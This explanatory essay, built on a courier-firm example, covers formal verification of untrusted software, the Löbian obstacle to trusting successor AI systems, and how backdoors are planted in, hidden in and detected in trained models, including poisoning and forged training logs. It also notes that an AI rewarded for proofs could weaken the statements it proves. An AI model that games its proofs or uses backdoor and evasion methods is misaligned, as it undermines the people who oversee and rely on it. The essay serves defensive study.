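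A dishonest contractor could do this deliberately. It could prove that the module leaves the settings alone "whenever every parcel has a negative weight", and hide the condition in a thousand lines of definitions. An AI that earns a reward for finished proofs has a similar incentive to weaken the statement. This is a good reason for the recipient to write the policy, as Necula proposed, and for someone at the firm to read it closely.

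The courier firm doesn't have to describe its goal if a change is only meant to make a module faster. The contractor can instead prove that the new module gives exactly the same plan as the old one for every possible input, so the old module serves as the specification. Requiring this proof would have caught both the reduced penalty and the neglected district. But the new module would keep every fault of the old one, and the method doesn't help when the firm wants better plans.

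### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, expense alone ruled out proofs for most software. The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, a *kernel* (the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

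In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced that it had completed a proof of confidentiality for a version of seL4 that runs on 64-bit ARM processors. The proof shows that, under stated assumptions, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. Earlier proofs cover integrity, the property the courier needs to protect its settings. If the planning module ran on such a kernel without permission to write to the settings, the courier would not need a separate proof that the module does not change them.

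AI has since made proofs much easier to write. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing them is an ideal job for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is Necula's argument with an AI as the untrusted supplier. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

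Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest effort so far. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running test programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The researchers had Claude prove that those test programs would pass on every input up to a certain size.

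According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). The proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The work took a few weeks, and Claude fixed some bugs along the way. Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) puts it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

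Comparing those few weeks directly with seL4's 20 person-years would be misleading, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, which is much stronger than showing that a program doesn't crash. A library with a backdoor could return a wrong answer, exit normally and still satisfy the weaker property, as long as no assertion caught the error. Keles, who is very optimistic about these methods, complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

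Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google proved something closer to what users want. In *AlphaProof Code*, they used AI agents to prove properties of the unmodified machine code of the main code library of Signal, a messaging service. One is *forward secrecy*, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

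A checker reads the 6.5 million lines so that people don't have to, but people still have to trust the 26,000 lines, which is about three times the length of seL4's program. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that searched for proofs worked on their own.

Compilers are less of a worry when a proof is about the compiled code. The Anthropic and Google proofs are of this kind, and so is one that the security company Zellic announced in October 2026 for a complete program on x86, the kind of processor found in most PCs. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one reason to work at this level is that the proof doesn't rely on a bug-free compiler. If Thompson's corrupted compiler had added a secret password to a program, a proof that the binary accepts only the real password would have failed.

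### Should people demand proofs from powerful AI?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI systems to meet requirements that humans specify and computers check. The systems would run on hardware designed to run only proof-carrying code. AI would write the proofs, and people could check them with simple programs instead of having to trust the AI. Researchers would also try to extract what neural networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about.

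Tegmark and Omohundro called this the only path to controllable AI with human-level generality or beyond. A very capable system might find a way around a safeguard that had worked in every test, but it could not do something mathematically impossible, however intelligent it was.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and many co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, develops the idea. Their approach would require a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI's effects, as the model describes them, meet the specification. The guarantee could be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of serious harm. For the courier, the world model would have to include the traffic and the drivers as well as the software.

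In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the two. The dangers people fear most from AI involve human bodies and societies, and nobody has models of these accurate enough to support a strong guarantee. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the current state of the world in great detail. Dickson did not expect progress in AI to remove these obstacles soon.

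Tegmark and Omohundro have since turned out to be right that finding proofs, which looked like a serious obstacle in 2023, would become easier. Dickson's objection still stands, because the new results concern software with unusually clear requirements. Everyone agrees that a program should not crash, and cryptographers have spent decades defining what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, conclude that the bottleneck is now specifications and models.

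The disagreement matters less for narrow requirements, such as proving that an AI system cannot write to its own settings or use a network connection its owner has closed. Dickson's objection has much less force there because the proof requires a model of a computer, not of society, although an attacker with physical access to the hardware could still break the model's assumptions. The courier can buy this sort of proof today for ordinary code. It could show that the module cannot change the number 20, but not that the module's plans serve the firm.

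## Can a system rely on a successor that reasons as well as it does?

Once the courier's checker accepts a proof that the planning module cannot write to the settings, the firm no longer has to worry about that module changing them. But suppose the contractor offers to replace the *decision module*, the part of the scheduling system that decides which future changes to install. The new module will approve later changes by its own reasoning, perhaps using proofs that nobody has written yet, so accepting it means relying on conclusions that the system has not seen.

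Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes it hard for a system to justify trusting a successor that reasons as well as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, now known as the *Löbian obstacle*, in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### An untrusted adviser and its proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent that has a *fallback* action and a *suggester*, a clever component that the agent does not fully trust. The suggester proposes a different action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback otherwise. A contractor could act as the suggester, as in proof-carrying code, with the owner's goal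 in place of a safety policy.

This agent never does worse than its fallback if everything its theory proves is true. Its *theory* is the set of axioms from which it derives its proofs, usually ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough for nearly all of mathematics.

Suppose the contractor proposes a new decision module of the same design, with its own suggester and its own fallback. The contractor has to prove three things:

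1. If the agent installs the module, the module will make the next decision.
2. The module's fallback is at least as good as the agent's present fallback.
3. Whatever the module actually chooses is at least as good as its own fallback.

To prove the third, the agent also has to prove that whatever the module proves is true. The module departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good, and the agent needs to know that such a proof is correct before it can conclude that the alternative is at least as good.

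### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "theory T proves the statement φ". The missing step is then □φ → φ, or "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this step only for statements that it can prove anyway. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the theorem as

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

It follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

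1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Make a second theory, T*, by adding to T the axiom that φ is false.
2. T* proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would be true.
3. Adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. So T* has just proved that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, T* must be inconsistent. Therefore T proves φ.

An agent that reasons in T can endorse every conclusion its successor might reach in T only if T proves □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new module's fallback, so the courier's system could prove that driving all the vans into a river is at least as good as today's route plan.

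If the firm added the missing step as an axiom, its axioms would contradict each other. Anything would then follow from them, so any contractor could supply a valid proof for any module, and the firm's check would not rule any module out.

If the firm keeps ZFC as it is, the contractor's proof fails at the third point. The agent then has to reject the new decision module, even if it is an exact copy of the current one. A Gödel machine likewise has to reject a rewrite that would turn it into another Gödel machine with the same axioms.

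If the successor sends back a proof of φ, the agent can still check the proof and believe φ. But it can't commit in advance to believing everything the successor will prove.

### Tiling agents and the ladder of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that would build successors with the same essential design, which would then do the same, and so on. They called these *tiling agents* because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

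One partial solution they discuss is to give each successor a weaker theory. Call ZFC T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven handovers the system reaches T₀ and cannot justify another. If the courier replaced its decision module every month, it would reach this limit in seven months. It could start with a stronger theory, but each successor would still be able to prove less than the one before.

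In 2013 Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove the next one reliable, so the handovers can continue forever. However, each proof covers only claims that something holds at every step, where a computer can check any single step. "The module never writes to the settings" is a claim of this kind, if a computer can simulate the system and its surroundings.

With discounting, an agent can also put claims about its total score into this form. If the discount factor is 0.9 and each step earns at most 1 point, everything after the first 50 steps is worth at most about 0.05. The agent can therefore replace a claim about an infinite total with a list of claims about finite ones. Fallenstein and Soares consider this more promising than the ladder but still regard the general problem as open.

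### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor can also stop an agent from doing anything. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave the choice to its next version, which runs the same code. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

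An agent that trusts every proof its successor makes in the agent's own theory can turn this argument into a formal proof. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't, so it presses the button instead. The Löbian obstacle is therefore useful here, and any way around it has to avoid bringing the paradox back. The ladder avoids this because an agent that starts at T₇ can put off pressing the button at most seven times.

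The courier's system could make the same mistake with a costly security repair. Each decision module might approve a replacement that still has the fault, because the replacement is supposed to fix it later. A deadline would prevent this, since the claim that the fault will be fixed by Friday is false if it isn't.

### Trusting a choice you cannot predict

The system could avoid this problem if it could work out everything its successor would do, but then it would gain little from a successor that reasons better. A chess agent can't predict every move of a stronger player, because if it could, it would already play as well.

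*Vingean reflection* is the problem of trusting a successor to pursue your goals when you can't predict its particular actions. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can foresee in detail what a smarter mind will do. People often trust their future selves in a similar way. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a driver plans a route to a new city but leaves the individual steps to their future self.

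Standard probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. If such a reasoner knew its successor would choose rationally, it could calculate every choice the successor would make. Researchers at MIRI developed *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets an agent hold probabilistic beliefs about agents like itself. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) explains that reflective oracles don't solve Vingean reflection either. They let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself, and no real computer seems able to do that.

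Demski and Garrabrant treat Vingean reflection as part of a larger problem, *robust delegation*, in which an agent wants to build a more intelligent successor that will pursue the agent's goals. Each has all the power in a different sense, the first agent because it decides what the successor will be like, and the successor because it is much more intelligent. The successor's job is difficult, like that of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's goals. The toddler's wishes may be confused or contradictory, and the adult may be able to make the toddler seem to want almost anything by choosing the right questions.

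Even an honest contractor who follows the order exactly can deliver a module whose version of the firm's goals is wrong in situations that nobody at the firm had thought about. Demski and Garrabrant argue that we don't yet know what it would mean for such a successor not to be malicious.

A successor may also drop its predecessor's safety measures. A *quantiliser* is an agent that avoids optimising too hard by picking at random from, say, the best 10 percent of plans that human dispatchers might have made, rather than searching for the plan with the highest score. If the scores of the dispatchers' plans are wrong by at most 2 points on average, the quantiliser will overestimate its chosen plan by at most 2/0.1 = 20 points on average. But a quantiliser has no particular reason to build another quantiliser, so the firm could lose this protection at the next upgrade.

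### Can probabilities replace proofs?

Companies test a new AI model and look at its record before they install it, without waiting for a proof in set theory. Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. So a system that requires only 99 percent confidence in its successor may avoid the obstacle the theorem creates.

Reasoning with probabilities doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. In 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues designed a system of probabilistic reasoning to get around it, but Fallenstein then found that the procrastination paradox arises in that system in almost the same form as in proof-based systems.

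*Logical induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, has been more successful. A *logical inductor* is a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Traditionally, beliefs count as sensible if no bookmaker can offer you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. A reasoner with limited computing power will fail this test because a bookmaker may have worked out something that the reasoner hasn't, so a logical inductor only has to avoid being easy to exploit.

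In the long run, a logical inductor trusts its later self. Roughly, assuming it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it already gives the statement a probability of about 90 percent or more. It can do this without knowing its later reasons, which is the kind of trust that Vingean reflection requires.

This guarantee holds only in the limit, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also concerns later stages of the same procedure, whereas a contractor's module might use a completely different procedure. An agent also has to make decisions as well as hold beliefs. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post, lists conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would tile, and reports that a logical inductor meets some of them in the limit.

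### When would an agent leave its successor alone?

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust as not wanting to modify another agent, given the opportunity. They then look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility trusts its own later versions.

The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. If its results depend only on how it behaves, then for any plan that includes a self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This assumption fails if, for example, a supplier works only with systems that run the supplier's decision module. The agent's results then also depend on the code it runs, and it may have a reason to modify itself.

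This first theorem avoids the real problem, because a single calculation makes every decision and no reasoner has to trust another. A realistic agent decides as it goes along, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of the paper's examples, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will choose red the other time with probability *q*, pressing red is worth 5*q* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red whenever *q* is above 2/3, even though choosing green both times would earn more. An agent like this could have good reason to modify itself.

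The paper's strongest theorem assumes that such failures don't happen. Under that assumption, an agent that knows its later choices will follow its decision rule sees no benefit in changing them, even if it doesn't know what they will be. But the theorem covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

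A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, is closer to the courier's situation than the earlier theorems, which treat self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work. In the new paper, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation (Demski, *Understanding Trust project update*, 2026). Even a delivery of new maps might damage the courier's decision module. Demski considers the paper an incremental improvement and has since worked on the decision theory for a further theorem in *Coherent Care* (2026).

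Demski has also begun to study trust between two different reasoners. The research profile *Abram Demski* describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. The question is when one inductor should trust the other. For someone hiring a contractor, an answer would be more useful than a theorem about self-trust.

Very few people work on these questions. When Demski advertised for collaborators in 2024, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still active in it. He also thought the theorems were far from yielding new advice for engineers.

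### How far does a good record go?

Suppose the courier firm tests the new decision module on 1,000 proposed changes and finds no mistakes. If those changes were a fair sample, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the module's error rate is below about 0.3 percent. That is probably enough for one change that the firm can reverse, given that the chess agent needed only a 71 percent chance that its contractor was honest.

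The module's record is weaker evidence about decisions unlike those in the sample. The firm could check the module's answers only where its staff could work out the right answer themselves, but it is buying a better reasoner for the cases where they can't. Demski also points out that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. A module that behaved well only because it was on trial would have the same record as one that always behaves well.

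Small risks also add up when each successor approves the next. If every handover has an independent 99 percent chance of preserving the goal, the goal has about a 71 percent chance of surviving 34 handovers and about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100. A related danger is that slightly imperfect agents that can modify themselves incur growing losses.

A system can do without a proof, as the objection says, but it still needs a reason to think that a module that was right in the cases the system could check will also be right in the others. That inference is a probabilistic version of the step from □φ to φ. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in a successor's source code.

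In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one commenter, apparently Demski, goes further and gives up on the Löbian approach. The commenter argues that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of the whole system is better than demanding a proof for every action. That seems more practical, although the existing probabilistic theorems still depend on assumptions that no real system meets.

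### What the courier can still outsource

A system that changes itself only when it has a proof cannot prove in general that a module reasoning from the same or stronger axioms will reach true conclusions, however reliable the module is. The system therefore can't use such a proof to justify giving the module its power of approval or adopting stronger axioms itself.

But the firm can keep the power of approval for itself by putting the proof checker on the same protected machine as the updater. Contractors can still replace the planner, the maps and the travel-time model. The firm's staff can believe that ZFC proves only true things, as most mathematicians do, even though ZFC cannot prove this about itself. The system doesn't have to justify keeping the checker, because that is the firm's decision. The drawback is that the firm's staff must approve any improvement to the checker themselves.

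The firm can also run a new decision module on a kernel such as seL4 and give the module no permission to write to the settings, so that the late-parcel penalty doesn't depend on the module's reasoning. The module could still approve a bad planner, so the firm would need a separate check for that.

One participant in the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which some level of the learning system stays fixed while the AI it produces becomes very capable. Someone objected in reply that if people don't understand the algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. This would be a serious problem for the courier if its new decision module were a trained network, because the firm would have no list of axioms to examine and would have to look for signs of tampering in the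 network's behaviour and weights.

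## Can tampering be found in a trained model?

The courier's contractor supplied a travel-time model along with the planning module, and the model is a file of weights. A programmer can find the line in the module's source code that sets the late-parcel penalty. The weights are unlabelled numbers, and every estimate depends on thousands of them at once, so nobody can find a comparable line there. Banerjee, who writes on AI integrity, points out that an attacker who plants poisoned examples in the training data can change a model's behaviour without leaving obvious traces in the finished model.

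Weights can't be checked directly against a source, as a binary can, because there is no record of what each weight is for. The firm can still test the model, search the weights for signs of tampering, or check how the contractor trained it.

Most research on these checks concerns *hidden behaviour*, such as a model giving the wrong travel time when it sees one secret depot code. Much less concerns *changed goals*, where a model works towards something its owner did not choose. A search that finds one may miss the other, because a hidden behaviour might appear once a year, while a changed goal can affect thousands of ordinary decisions.

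### The stop sign and the sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to clearly describe the threat from outsourced training. In its scenario, a user sends a trainer a neural network's design and a set of training data, and the trainer sends back weights. The user tests the weights on examples the trainer has never seen, and accepts them if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer wants a model that passes this test but misbehaves whenever a secret trigger is present.

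The researchers trained a network to recognise American traffic signs. When a stop sign had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, the network identified it as a speed limit sign. On ordinary images, its accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. They then retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, as a buyer might when adapting a downloaded model. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by 25 percent on average when the trigger was present.

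Both results concern hidden behaviour, which the user's test misses because triggers are rare. If the courier tests its travel-time model on 1,000 past orders and the secret depot code appears in one order in a million, the test has about a 0.1 percent chance of including the code.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a bigger budget would not help a firm find a backdoor, even if it paid for a billion tests or hired experts to study the weights.

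In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

Write *h* for an honestly trained model and *h̃* for the tampered one, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. For any application *x*, whoever holds the key can quickly compute an almost identical *x′* such that

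h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient program can distinguish *h̃* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the bank is allowed to see.

**The bank can only query the model.** The theorem for this case covers every kind of model and every training method. It assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The trigger works like a digital signature that only the key's holder can produce, so finding even one application on which the two models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature. If valid signatures were as rare as one in 2¹²⁸, a bank that tried a billion random applications a second for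 a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding an application with a valid signature.

An expert who could read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since this construction does not hide it. The expert still could not trigger the backdoor, but the bank would have good reason to reject the model.

**The bank can inspect the weights.** Here the theorems are more alarming but cover much less. The main one concerns *random Fourier features*, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer:

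h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the right data and tampers only with the random draws. No efficient program can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. This assumes that certain problems about *lattices* (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same kind of problem.

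A second construction covers another simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. It relies on the assumption that *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint pattern planted in random data, is infeasible.

These two theorems do not show that a large language model could hide a backdoor from everyone who studies it. Developers usually train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers would survive that training. Even with the backdoors that resist inspection, anyone who sees one application both before and after the trigger is added can trigger the backdoor on any other application, so investigators would need only one well-documented incident to do the same.

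The bank also can't reliably remove a backdoor by training the model a little further itself. The researchers proved that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and stays unchanged under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. Another defense they considered, averaging the model's answers over slightly altered versions of each application, works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

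All of these theorems concern hidden behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) offered this reply to the earlier theorems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, comparing it to washing your hands without first looking for germs.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three steps has a 15 percent chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost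 certainly right.

The courier could use a similar method if travel times followed a simple rule, such as a fixed time for loading plus a fixed time per kilometre. Suppose it distrusts the model's estimate for an order 10 kilometres away. It asks the model about two randomly chosen orders instead, and gets 45 minutes for 20 kilometres and 60 minutes for 30. A straight line through those two points gives 30 minutes for 10 kilometres. The courier repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. The suspicious order never reaches the model, so a trigger in it has no effect.

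The method doesn't rely on the contractor's honesty, but it has two main conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the courier can check with a modest random sample. The true answers must also be close to a simple mathematical function, and the courier must know this independently. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials and a class called *Fourier-heavy* functions, which includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that the inputs follow a known distribution.

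In the basic version for linear functions with *n* inputs, the model and the true answers must fit the line 20*n* times more tightly than the final guarantee. With five inputs and a guarantee of ten minutes, both must be within six seconds of the line on nearly every order, and traffic is too irregular for that. A refined version loses less precision if the errors in the true answers are random rather than malicious.

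Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. The method removes hidden behaviour from models whose right answers follow a simple function of a known form. It offers little for a model that writes code or plans a business, because nobody knows of any such function for those tasks.

### Checking the training run

If the finished weights can hide a backdoor, the courier could check how the contractor produced them. Repeating the training would be expensive, and two runs rarely produce identical weights even without tampering.

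*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that the trainer keep a diary. It saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier takes one saved set of weights, *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps and compares its result, *W′*ₜ₊ₖ, with the next saved set. It accepts the step if the distance between them is small:

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ

The tolerance δ allows for differences between machines. The proposal's experiments suggested that forging a diary would take at least as much work as training the model.

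*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon contradicted that claim by describing ways to forge a training log with less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reported that the one practical method worked only if the forger could choose a long checkpoint interval and a generous error tolerance, both of which the verifier sets. But the paper's own forgeries worked under many settings and took a fraction of the computation that method needed.

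They traced the problem to two features of the scheme. Nobody has an accurate model of how much honest runs differ, so a forger can hide false steps within the tolerance. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest changes in weights, and a forger can make sure those are genuine. The group, which included some of the scheme's inventors, concluded that a provably secure version would require solving open problems in learning theory.

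A better solution is to remove the need for a tolerance. Honest runs differ because computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, and the differences grow over millions of steps.

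*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds each intermediate result, and records which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor who repeats the run copies those rounding decisions. On three types of NVIDIA processor, the trainer and auditor got identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

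If the trainer and auditor end up with different final weights, they can quickly find where their runs diverged. They compare hashes of the weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then needs to repeat only a short stretch of training. The scheme works if at least one auditor is honest, and a client could have competing trainers audit each other. However, the auditor must repeat the whole run, which few clients could afford for a large model.

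Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduced this overhead by replaying only a random 1 percent of training steps. Their system records a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and links the records so that nobody can change one later without detection. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

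A 1 percent sample is likely to catch a cheat who needs many false steps. The chance of missing all of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, for 250 false steps and below 1 percent for 500. Sampling alone would miss a single false step 99 times in 100, which is why the fingerprints matter. In the experiments, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning.

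The practical version uses a scrambled program on the trainer's computer to keep its records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter that program. The courier's trusted base would include this program, even though it runs on the contractor's machine.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A contractor that refuses to show anyone its data or weights could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that every training step used the data and weights the trainer had committed to in advance.

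Such proofs are slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often random and far more complex. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, a 2024 proof system needed 22 minutes for one step of training an image classifier on a batch of only 16 images, while their own method took 6 seconds.

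*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by proving how well the finished model scores instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to a final set of weights, and the auditor then chooses the test inputs. The work of checking the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. This stops a contractor from advertising one model's score and delivering a different model. But it still tests only chosen inputs, so it would miss a backdoor for the same reason the bank's queries would.

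### What an honest run lets through

Even a perfect check of the training run shows only that the contractor followed the stated procedure on the stated data. The random Fourier features backdoor passes that check because the contractor uses both as stated and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply those numbers, that the contractor prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

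These remedies suit a client who knows exactly what training it wants and needs only computing power. The courier hired its contractor partly for expertise, so the contractor also chose the data and the method. Proof that the contractor followed its own plan therefore gives the courier much less assurance.

The data may also be poisoned without the contractor's knowledge, since language models learn from text that strangers put on the internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor to a similar degree in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to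 poison. The models were trained on 6 to 260 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, 250 documents are about one in a million for the largest model. The same pattern held for poisoned *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

A verified record of the run would include those 250 documents, but nobody reading it would know which they were. The record becomes more useful once someone identifies a malicious document, because a buyer with a certificate from Liu and Sharma's system can then check whether the trainer used it.

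### Learning the attacker's rule

A defender may be able to learn the trigger rule of a backdoor that enters only through poisoned data, a weakness that the strongest theoretical backdoors lack. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who has a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and puts it into a model only through the labels on training examples. If the model then responds correctly to new triggers, ordinary training must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

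Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 triggers. When the backdoor depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender reconstructed the rule with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Both sides did no better than guessing when the secret rule involved all 16 numbers in a much more complicated way.

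The hard part for the defender is getting the examples. In further tests, Kaneko used an existing tool that searches a suspect model for likely triggers. When the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, the tool's examples were as good as ones labelled with the attacker's own rule. For three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and at ten phrases most attempts failed. The courier might also collect examples after an incident by noting which orders had received absurd travel times.

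This result is good news about poisoned data, but it doesn't cover a contractor who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers. Kaneko cites work from 2024 in which researchers built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A defender who can see those weights may still be unable to trigger the backdoor.

### Searching real models

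Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) says that a poisoned model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so a scanner has very little to observe. It also cites experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors that the researchers had planted.

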